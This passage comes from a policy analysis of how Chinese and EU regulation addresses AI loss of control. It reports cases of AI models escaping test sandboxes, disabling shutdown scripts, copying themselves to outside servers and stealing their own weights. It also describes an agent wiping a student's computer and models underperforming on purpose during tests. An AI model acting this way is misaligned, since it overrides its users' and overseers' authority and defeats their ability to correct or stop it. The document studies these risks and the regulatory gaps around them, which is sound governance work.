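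The principle on preventing loss of control remains, but its emphasis has changed. It now begins with AI agents whose behaviour gets out of control and ends with keeping AI under human control at all times. Human survival has moved to a different principle, which calls for prompt action against risks that endanger it. The introduction to the principles also encourages work on shared norms for "catastrophic" AI risks. Elsewhere in the same document, TC260 uses 失控 ("loss of control") for a single robot that malfunctions and disrupts the other machines in a warehouse or on a production line, so readers can only tell from context which sense is meant.

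TC260 sorts risks into three families, and loss of control is spread across all of them. It treats deception and refusal to obey as "inherent" risks, meaning flaws in the model itself. It classes an agent that launches a cyberattack on its own initiative as an "application" risk. Escape from human control belongs to the third family, 衍生 risks, which the official English version calls "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. In the Chinese text, this third family takes up about two pages and its countermeasures about one. Application risks take up about six pages, and the appendix on managing agent risks about nine.

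The third family sounds like a matter of side effects, but some Chinese experts define it more sharply. 光明网's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026), a news report on drawing boundaries for AI agents, covers a talk by Fang Binxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. For Fang, the core of derivative risk is an agent that does things people neither want nor authorised, even when the technology has no defect. There is no evidence that AI is conscious, Fang said, but it needn't be. If an agent gives its goal more weight than its constraints, it may treat human intervention as an obstacle. Fang proposed four limits:

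- AI may plan, but not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- It may improve itself, but not approve its own evolution.
- It may use resources, but not set up a cycle of expansion on its own.
- It may use tools, but not extend its own permissions.

This is a good account of loss of control in the larger sense, and Fang gave it to an audience of Chinese language-model researchers.

TC260's method for grading risks is less suited to loss-of-control risk. Regulators are supposed to judge the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The first and third depend on how people use the system. A model that its developer is still testing has no public users and perhaps no settled application, so it could receive a low grade just when people know least about its behaviour. Regulators can avoid this only by letting a high level of intelligence justify a high grade on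 its own.

TC260 also still calls promoting innovation the "first priority", although the same sentence makes preventing safety risks the starting point and the ultimate aim of the work. The framework's practical measures lean towards innovation and include regulatory "sandboxes" in which companies may make mistakes and correct them. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on the framework, quotes officials and experts on contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components, guardrails and testing. None of them mentions AI escaping human control, the subject of the framework's most striking passages.

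### Xi's sentence and the Five-Year Plan

TC260's wording on human control came from a speech Xi gave on 17 July 2026 at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (陈, 2026), a People's Daily article about China's role in global AI governance, quotes the relevant part. Xi asked for close attention to AI's inherent and derivative risks. He called for systems of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Two months later, TC260 repeated most of that sentence word for word in its principle on preventing loss of control.

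Part of Xi's sentence also matches AI Plus. In item 14, the State Council had told officials to set up technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and had listed hallucinations, bias and black-box models as the risks to prevent. Xi said the same three systems should keep AI under human control. If ministries act on his speech, they could use the monitoring system they build for AI Plus to detect escaped models without anyone amending the programme. That would be close to the opposite of crowding out, since the adoption programme would have supplied the means of dealing with the risk. But it depends on ministries following the broader purpose in the speech rather than only the narrower one written into the programme.

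Xi saw no conflict between the two aims, and in the same speech he wanted AI to "empower" every industry. Chinese officials may also mean something more political by "human control" than AI researchers do. Sheehan and Singer describe the fear as one of AI escaping human, "and therefore the party's", control. A model that refuses to shut down would threaten both, but a model that obeys a dissident would threaten only the party's control.

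The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, takes up the economic theme. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (杨, 2026), published in a Party magazine, quotes a passage in which the planners promise to deepen and expand AI Plus, improve governance and bring about a "revolutionary leap" in productivity. The passage doesn't mention loss of control, but this is weak evidence that the concern disappeared from policy, because it is a single passage about growth from a plan for the whole country.

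The rest of the quoted essay is better evidence of a sceptical outlook. Its author describes AI as a new kind of production tool, with no consciousness or values of its own, and warns that fears such as "machines replacing humans" could lead to strategic misjudgement. This combines the diffusion framing with a reason to doubt the risk. An official who agreed would probably write little about loss of control, whichever term for AI was in use.

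But that was in June 2026, and writers in the Party's press have since taken a different position. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026) asked who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. The article, published on the website of Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, reported that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. It blamed lax American regulation for the breach and insisted that refusing to develop AI is never the answer.

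In November the journal itself went further. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青, 2026), an article on the challenges of governing AI globally, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The blog post also cautions that the Chinese term, 智能爆发, can mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and that the article can be read as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

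It did not recommend slowing down. A follow-up on the journal's website 求是网, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends leaving industry reasonable room to experiment, releasing AI's value for the real economy, and drawing safety red lines that nobody may cross, but doesn't specify where those lines are.

Foreign observers disagree about how much Chinese policymakers worry about losing control of AI. A September column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argues that Beijing worries more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue agents. It adds that China had just dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings as "fearmongering". According to the summary of CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Their own texts support this fairly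 well, since a target of 90% adoption would be hard to explain if officials believed AI might soon become ungovernable.

### Is China aiming at AGI?

AI Plus does not mention loss of control, and what this implies about Chinese policy depends on what Chinese leaders want. If they mainly want useful applications, AI Plus is a fair statement of their policy. If they are also trying to build AGI, it leaves out the part of their work where loss of control is most plausible.

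Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, takes the second view. He sees frontier breakthroughs and diffusion through the economy as inseparable parts of one strategy. Successful applications bring money and political support for frontier research, which then makes better applications possible. His evidence goes back to the national AI plan of 2017, which he reads as making "generalizable" intelligence a research goal. A year later, Xi urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI. In 2020, the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute, BIGAI, to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. The city published measures to explore "new paths toward AGI" in 2023, and Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025. Johnson thinks AI Plus then made applied AGI a benchmark of national modernisation.

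Sheehan reads AI Plus as a choice to favour applications. The State Council doesn't cite AGI as the source of the changes it expects, and pays fairly little attention to frontier development. China has limited money, chips and talent for AI, and this programme is the Party's biggest effort to direct them. Another analyst, Julian Gewirtz, suggests that the public focus on applications could be a smokescreen for work on AGI. Sheehan takes this seriously and can't rule it out, but he thinks where the Party directs resources probably shows what it wants most.

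Sheehan's reading of the AI Plus text is more convincing than Johnson's. Johnson infers an interest in AGI from the State Council's enthusiasm for agents and large models, but agents can do routine work, such as handling a factory's invoices, without being AGI. Johnson is more convincing about the rest of the system. BIGAI's purpose is clearly AGI, and even AI Plus supports research on new model architectures and very large computing clusters. The two positions are compatible if the State Council put applications first in its national programme while local governments and research institutes pursued more ambitious goals.

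Some of the disagreement comes from translation. The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The first two characters can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the same phrase can refer to AGI or to the general-purpose models that companies already sell.

Johnson's article illustrates the difficulty. He describes Beijing's 2023 measures as concerning "AGI" in his main text, but in his notes their title refers to "General Artificial Intelligence". He writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese term, although he has already quoted it from the 2017 national AI plan. He also concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy, relying on a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry discussed 通用大模型 alongside models for specific industries. Given that contrast, the phrase almost certainly means general-purpose models. A 2023 competition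 in Inner Mongolia, which drew more than 120 companies and came with a centre for combining "general AI" with industry, also sounds more like an effort to find uses for existing models.

The phrase can also mean AGI. *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (范, 2026), a newspaper essay by a researcher at an industry-ministry centre on what kind of AGI people need, prints the English letters "AGI" after the phrase. The essay shows that a writer can adopt the diffusion framing and still worry about losing control of AI. It compares AGI to steam engines and electricity, which is typical of that framing, but it also warns that models may strategically disguise themselves during training or monitoring, and that they can get around external guardrails. It argues that people need "governable" generality, which they can observe, trace and constrain.

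The most reliable clue to whether 通用 refers to general-purpose AI or AGI is what the text compares 通用 systems with. A text that contrasts them with models for banking or steelmaking is probably about general-purpose AI, while one that compares them with human abilities is probably about AGI.

Chinese companies' work may affect regulation more than the State Council's intentions do. In jacquesthibs's account, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese regulators therefore have domestic cases to worry about, even if their leaders only ever wanted AI to improve factories.

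### The timing and the claim

Loss of control became more prominent in Chinese policy after AI Plus began, whereas the simplest form of the crowding-out claim implies that it would have faded. Between 2024 and 2026, the risk went from being described as one future scenario to being described as a list of observed behaviours. It also moved from a technical committee's framework to a speech by the country's leader.

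AI Plus might still have slowed the growth in Chinese policy writing about loss of control without stopping it. AI became much more capable in those two years, and models escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, so one would expect any government to write more about the risk. Incidents clearly influenced Framework 3.0, since it describes them. They explain Xi's speech less convincingly, because he gave it within about a week of the Hugging Face breach, and the 2024 scenario came long before both the speech and the breach.

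The increase was also uneven, with nearly all of it coming from the CAC, its standards committee (TC260), Xi and the Party's press. AI Plus, the clearest adoption text, came from the economic planners, who left the risk out even though another arm of the state had described it a year earlier. TC260 invited sector regulators to adopt its risk-grading system but didn't require them to. The pattern fits crowding out through divided responsibilities better than it fits a general loss of attention. It also fits a harmless division of labour, in which the planners promote AI and the CAC deals with its dangers.

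The NDRC's next major text should help show whether AI Plus omitted loss of control because of its timing or because industrial goals crowded it out. AI Plus was published in 2025, before the incidents of 2026 and Xi's statement on human control, so it doesn't show how the NDRC would write today. If the commission now issues new adoption targets that still mention only hallucinations and bias, timing will be a less plausible explanation. If it repeats Xi's sentence and assigns a ministry to act on it, the case for crowding out in China will be much weaker.

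None of these texts creates a duty that courts could enforce against developers. AI Plus is an instruction to officials, the three frameworks are guidance, and the rest are speeches and articles. Xi put laws first among the systems he wanted. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

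## Do China's binding rules reach a system that escapes control?

China has binding rules on AI and enforces them, but most of the duties begin when a company offers a service to the public. Few would apply to a model that escaped while its developer was still testing it. In May 2026 regulators published a policy on AI agents that comes closer to addressing loss of control, but they can't fine anyone for ignoring it.

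### Release controls written for content

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they made China the first country with binding rules on generative AI. They bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC, and in practice must do so before launch.

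When a provider breaks the Measures, officials first turn to the penalties in existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If none apply, they can issue a warning, order the provider to fix the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

Officials do act against AI products. HSF Kramer, a law firm, describes a national campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2025. By 20 June officials had taken down more than 3,500 AI products, including some agents, and shut down or penalised more than 3,700 accounts. The next phase targeted people who used AI to impersonate others or spread rumours and pornography.

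The filing system gives officials a way to hold back a model that is dangerous in itself, as Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests in its title. (Mythos is a model that the American developer Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking.) But the system is much less likely to help officials identify which models are dangerous. A model could refuse every forbidden political question and still disable its own shutdown script. China's earlier AI rules dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data, as the lawyer Sarah Zhao notes in *China's new AI rules*, and gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents.

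Officials might learn of the danger in some other way. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a British testing sandbox, for example, the CAC could have asked the company about the escape before the next launch. But the Measures do not require anyone to ask. Suspending a service would also do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded, and many Chinese developers publish their weights.

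Internal deployment is the larger gap. The Measures exclude research, development and internal use, which IAPP attributes to an attempt to balance innovation against security. A company could therefore use an unreleased model for months to write code and train its successor without filing anything. Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model would involve this kind of work.

AI Plus can't have caused this gap, because the Measures are two years older. The drafters seem to have thought of AI mainly as a source of content, like a website or a news app. This view differs from the diffusion framing but had a similar effect, because a service used only inside the company has no audience to protect.

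One set of rules, China's 2023 measures on ethics review, does apply before release. It requires outside experts to re-examine research on highly autonomous decision-making systems meant for settings with risks to safety or health. That could cover software for driving cars or running a hospital ward. A general model isn't meant for a particular setting during training, so its developer could argue that the requirement doesn't apply.

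### The Cybersecurity Law and AI companions

Lawmakers added an article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Article 20, the government will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. These are all tasks for the state. The article doesn't require companies to monitor their models, so it sets no penalty for failing to do so. It mainly serves as a basis for later rules.

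Older parts of the same law are more promising. They require "network operators", including generative AI providers, to manage cybersecurity risks. A company can be a network operator just by running its own network, whether or not it releases a model to the public. The revised law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the gravest breaches, such as those that disable critical infrastructure. A regulator could try to treat a model's escape as a failure to secure the developer's network. But lawmakers wrote these duties with hackers and technical faults in mind, and a developer with excellent defences against outsiders might still be very poorly defended against its own model.

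The rules on human-like AI services address a different danger. They bind providers of companion chatbots, whose duties arise from offering the service to users. HSF Kramer says the CAC's December 2025 draft deals with privacy, emotional dependence and the protection of vulnerable people, especially minors. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. This is a duty of human control, and a company could hardly meet it without some way to interrupt its chatbot. But it protects users in distress and wouldn't help anyone find a model running on somebody else's servers.

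### The May 2026 policy on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued their Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents. They define these agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. The NDRC's involvement is notable because it had earlier written AI Plus without mentioning loss of control.

Accounts differ on how much force the Opinions have. Zhao lists AI agents among three subjects China newly regulated in July 2026, which could suggest that binding rules on agents began then. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls the Opinions "high-level opinions". The government's announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), refers to "implementation guidelines".

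The official text supports the weaker reading. In the translation included in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the ten items on security contain no fines or compliance deadlines. The nearest thing to a sanction is item 14, under which industry bodies would run a voluntary credit-rating scheme and discipline firms "lawfully" for abuses such as false advertising. In item 5, the three agencies call for faster research into regulations on agents, which suggests they don't consider this policy to be such a regulation. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal ministry rules can create administrative penalties, and the agent policy was issued as "opinions", which are none of these. It is therefore soft law, although officials can still enforce other laws against the same conduct.

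#### Who decides

Item 6 sorts an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. An AI agent that books travel might compare fares by itself, book a seat once the user agrees, and leave any decision to borrow money to the user. Users should keep the right to know what the agent does and the final say over its autonomous actions, and the agent should never go beyond what they authorised.

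This is a sensible way to design a product, but it is hard to apply. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer at Ant Group, said at a computing conference in October that agents work mainly through natural language, which is too ambiguous to define the limits of control precisely. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, gave an example from his laboratory. A student told an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data. *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026) reports both talks.

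The student gave a clear instruction and in principle had the final say, but neither helped because the agent acted before anyone could object. An agent that hid its actions would make the problem worse, since users can't veto an action they don't know about.

#### Blocking, recovery and "loss of operational control"

Item 2 of the Opinions, which is about improving developers' tools, also refers to discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. A developer that could do all of this reliably would have solved much of the problem of loss of control. But the Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside an English version, is only an instruction to develop safety tools that strengthen these abilities, and doesn't oblige any company to have such tools before running an agent.

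Item 8 names "loss of operational control" as a risk, at the end of a list with poisoned data, privacy leaks, tampered algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Given the other items, the phrase probably has its narrower, operational meaning. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) supports this reading. An official there names "behavioural" loss of control (行为失控) as a risk right after discussing phone assistants and cloud-based agents. The words would also fit an agent that copied itself to another company's servers, but the remedy in item 8 is research into security technology and testing, with no mention of finding and shutting down copies.

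Item 11 contains the strictest controls, which depend on how an agent is used. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and to require filing, testing and recalls under existing laws and standards. For entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-discipline. An agent that approves loans would face closer scrutiny than one that writes code for its own developer, because the coding might well count as office work. Yet the coding agent may have far more opportunity to escape, since it can run programs and perhaps reach the machines that train the next model.

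Many Chinese experts would find this worry exaggerated. According to Geopolitechs, they think loss-of-control scenarios assume agents with unlimited resources and permissions, when people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and shut it down. A company that used all these safeguards would be much safer. But some of the models discussed in TC260's latest framework disabled a shutdown script, so regulators need some way to check that the safeguards work, and the Opinions don't provide one for an agent inside its developer's laboratory.

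The Opinions are mixed evidence on crowding out. The CAC official called them a "concrete measure" for carrying out AI Plus and repeated its adoption target for 2027. The adoption programme therefore led to China's first policy devoted to agents, including its language on human decisions and loss of control. But the same focus on adoption shaped the controls, which depend on the sector where an agent operates and hardly at all on the underlying model's capabilities.

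#### From opinions to licences

Parts of the policy may be becoming law. In November 2026 the industry ministry issued a notice on network access for devices with built-in agents. 中金在线's *中经评论：划界立规引导AI健康发展* (2026), a commentary, says that the ministry is regulating the AI inside a device as well as its hardware, with the ultimate aim of keeping AI under human control. 人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) says in its headline that agents preinstalled on phones will need a licence to work. Manufacturers already can't sell a phone in China without a network-access licence, so the ministry can penalise them by refusing one.

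This is the clearest case of Chinese officials attaching the language of human control to an enforceable requirement. It is also a purely industrial rule, since it applies to the licensing of phones and so does not cover a model in a data centre.

Meanwhile, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary self-discipline pact on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). The pact covers trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them.

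### Who pays when an agent does harm

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published 24 provisions on how judges should decide disputes involving AI. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that they are a judicial policy document, which creates no new law and isn't a formal judicial interpretation. They still carry considerable practical authority because they set out how courts across the country should apply existing statutes.

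The court made ordinary fault the general basis of liability for harm caused by AI, unless a law provides otherwise. A victim must usually prove that a developer, provider or user was at fault, and the AI system itself can't be liable. When deciding fault, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how far they could foresee and control the danger.

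A Hangzhou case shows how hard it can be to win on this basis. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes a user who asked a chatbot about university admissions in June 2025. The chatbot gave the wrong address for a campus, insisted it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue. The user sued, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026.

Under the court's list of factors, greater autonomy could either raise or lower a developer's liability. It could raise the duty of care, because someone who releases a system that acts without supervision should take more precautions. But the more autonomous a system is, the more easily its developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen or controlled what it did. Courts will have to choose between these readings case by case.

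China's non-binding documents could affect how courts assess liability. Now that TC260 has published its list of reported cases, a developer whose model evades shutdown in 2027 will find it harder to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable. The agent Opinions might also help a judge decide what a careful company would have done.

Liability still has serious limits as a protection against loss of control. If a model escapes without harming anyone, nobody has a reason to sue, and no developer could pay for a permanent catastrophe. Victims may also struggle to prove fault when the developer holds the logs. Courts can grant injunctions before harm is complete, but CADE's *China's Supreme People's Court issues AI-generated content guidelines* describes this power as applying to AI-generated content, such as a fake sexual video. The other harms that Lv (2026) lists in *China's Top Court Issues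 First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* are also mostly familiar, including misuse of personal data, price discrimination and accidents with autonomous vehicles.

According to Zhao, the court chose a fault standard to avoid excessive liability that could discourage innovation while the industry is young. This is fairly direct evidence that concern for industrial growth has made a Chinese legal rule weaker than it might have been. It is only partial evidence of crowding out, because the standard lowers developers' exposure to liability for every kind of AI harm, not just loss of control.

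### The missing AI law

China still has no general AI law. The justice minister, He Rong, said in March 2026 that the government would speed up research on AI legislation that year. The State Council also called for faster progress in its 2026 legislative plan and mentioned rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. On 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised to accelerate a "basic and comprehensive" law, as reported in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

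Three days later the national legislature ended a session without adopting an AI statute. Xinhua's November *Roundup* (2026) lists new laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. Lawmakers did ratify an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, so China has moved faster on an international body for AI than on a domestic law.

Rules for particular sectors are also moving faster. In August lawmakers reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's August *Roundup* (2026). Starting with these vehicles makes sense because they are already on the roads and can kill people. But a legislature that regulates AI sector by sector may never cover a model that isn't specific to any of them.

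Besides the general law and rules for important applications, the NDRC wants safety standards that cover the whole life cycle of AI. Wang doesn't mention loss of control in the Caixin report, but the life cycle includes the months before release, when the Interim Measures don't apply. The law will close the largest gap in China's present rules if it gives developers enforceable duties during those months. If it relies on voluntary standards instead, a Chinese company will still be able to train and use a highly autonomous model internally without telling a regulator.

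## Does the EU's general-purpose model category cover loss of control?

Unlike China's binding rules, the European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI both by use and by model, so it could in principle apply to a dangerous general model that no hospital or factory has bought. It covers loss of control indirectly, through a binding duty in the Act and a voluntary code that names the risk. It is unclear how far the Act applies to unreleased models, which is also the main gap in Chinese law.

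### Rules for a known purpose

Most of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) concerns particular uses of AI. It classifies some as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, along with the use of AI as a safety component in products like lifts and medical devices. Anyone who supplies a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, keep records, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible.

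Whether the factory scheduler is high-risk depends on how it is used, even though the model inside it is the same. If it only assigns jobs to machines, it is probably not high-risk. If it assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, it falls under the employment heading, and its supplier owes all of these duties.

The oversight duty in Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard its output, and safely halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. A hiring agent that kept running after being told to shut down would fail this requirement.

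Article 14 addresses only risks that arise from a system's intended purpose or from misuse that its supplier could reasonably foresee. A supplier can anticipate how a recruiter might misuse a hiring tool, but a general model in its developer's test environment has no intended purpose of this kind. Nor does Article 14 require anyone to build a stop button that still works once the model is running on another company's servers. It is a good rule for operational loss of control, which is mostly what it was meant to address.

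### A category for models

The original 2021 proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations, as systems like ChatGPT made clear that a list of uses would leave gaps.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems. Every provider of such a model must produce documentation and a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which depends on whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

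Because these capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations per second, would reach that total in about twelve days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

Training computation is only a rough guide to whether a model could escape. A smaller model with good tools and a long time to work might be more dangerous than a larger one without them. The Act partly allows for this, since a provider can argue that its large model doesn't belong in the class, and the Commission can add a smaller one. The criteria for adding a model include its autonomy and the tools it can use.

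Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

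### Where loss of control enters

None of those articles mentions loss of control. The AI Act comes closest in Recital 110, whose examples of systemic risk include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals explain a law's purpose, and courts use them to interpret its articles, but they can't create duties by themselves. Lawmakers were also fairly cautious in including these examples, presenting them as risks that "international approaches" had identified.

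The binding definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), was not obviously written with an escaped model in mind. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer through the firms that build on its model to their customers.

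A flaw in a model that half of Europe's banks use would easily meet this definition. An escaped model might have no customers, and so no reach in the commercial sense, but the risk could still qualify because foreseeable harm to public security is an alternative to reach. The value-chain condition is a bigger obstacle. A developer's lawyer could argue that a model which copied itself to rented servers had spread, but not through a chain of suppliers and customers.

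This argument probably fails. Lawmakers named self-replication as a systemic risk in the recital, so it would be strange if they had excluded it in the definition. The Commission also takes the wider view. Its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the large-scale harms that providers must address. But a press release doesn't settle the meaning of a statute, and the EU's courts have not yet had a case on this question.

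The 2025 code of practice explicitly covers loss of control, which is one of the four risks that companies signing it must always consider. The passage that Barrett and colleagues reproduce from the code lists possible sources of the risk, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and power-seeking. The Chinese framework of September 2026 has a similar list, but unlike the code, it does not require companies to act on the risk.

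### From scenario to decision

The safety chapter of the code is mostly a procedure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each signatory to write a framework stating in advance how it will judge and respond to risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the company goes through the steps for each major decision, such as a release or a large training run.

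Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model that writes and runs code by itself. The developer has already listed loss of control as a risk, so it starts by writing scenarios. In one, the model is fixing bugs overnight when it finds a password, copies itself to a rented server and deletes the logs.

The developer then has to find out how plausible this is by gathering existing research, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities and guard against deception, including the model deliberately performing badly because it recognises a test. The developer must normally also bring in independent evaluators.

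A signatory uses the results to place the model in a risk tier. For loss of control, it must define the tiers by capability, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Our developer might put a model in the lowest tier if it can find a stray password, in the next if it can copy itself to an outside server when told to, and in the highest if it can do so while evading a security team. The developer must also say which safeguards each tier requires.

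Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. It may proceed only if the risk is acceptable; otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this cycle continues until every identified risk is acceptable. The commitment applies to developing and using the model as well as selling it, so a signatory that follows the code as written could have to stop a training run.

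The obvious weakness is that the company sets its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. It has to send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, and officials can object. But the code sets no common limit for all companies, and a company in a hurry to release its next model has an incentive to set its highest tier just above that model's capabilities.

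Tiers based on capabilities also suit misuse risks better than loss of control. If a model can design a pathogen, the risk depends mostly on who can use it. A model that can escape may never try to, so a developer also needs to know about its propensities. The code allows tiers to consider propensities but doesn't require it, which is understandable because nobody can measure them reliably. As a result, the compulsory part of the tier covers only one of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues think a severe loss of control would need.

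Some of the code's practical requirements are better than its procedure. Signatories must protect a model's weights from insiders, and the drafters counted the model itself as a possible insider. The drafters also ask for sandboxes that make it harder for a model to copy its own weights out of the company. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning of it, and such breaches expressly include a model stealing its own weights.

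### Does the Act apply before release?

The definition in Article 3(63) leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before release. On their own, these provisions would put a model that escaped from a pre-release test outside the Act.

Other provisions, however, suggest that the Act applies to a model before its release. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development, and according to Recital 110, systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model". The duty to notify the Commission can begin before training has finished. These duties would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release.

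The answer probably depends on the company's plans for the model:

| Model | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Already on the EU market, and also in use inside the company | Yes. Internal use doesn't cancel the duties that came with release. |
| Unreleased, but the company intends to sell it in the EU | Disputed. The company must prepare for its duties, but an escape during testing may fall under the research exception. |
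| Never intended for release | Probably not, unless the company's internal use affects other people. |

The qualification in the last row comes from Recital 97, under which the duties shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's invoices would qualify, but one that writes the code for the company's next chatbot might not, because that work could be essential to a product. A model that broke into another company and read its customers' data would affect people's rights, but a risk assessment done after the break-in would be too late to prevent it.

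The Article 2(8) exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but this exception may not apply when a model escapes its sandbox and reaches a real company's servers. The Act defines such testing as something a company sets out to do, with a system that has an intended purpose. A developer that meant to keep its model in a sandbox could reasonably argue that it never ran a real-world test.

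These questions became practical in the summer of 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the rules, even though an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). For each model, it matters whether the company had already released it in the EU, but *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission declined to say which versions were available there.

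The AI Office may not need to win this argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in the EU and must assess and mitigate the risks of those models whatever happens in their laboratories. If an unreleased model escapes a sandbox, officials can ask whether the company's safeguards for its released models are any better. They would then treat the escape as evidence of poor risk management, not as the offence itself. This would be a sensible use of the Act, but it wouldn't help with a company that kept its most dangerous model entirely to itself.

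### The code after the Digital Omnibus

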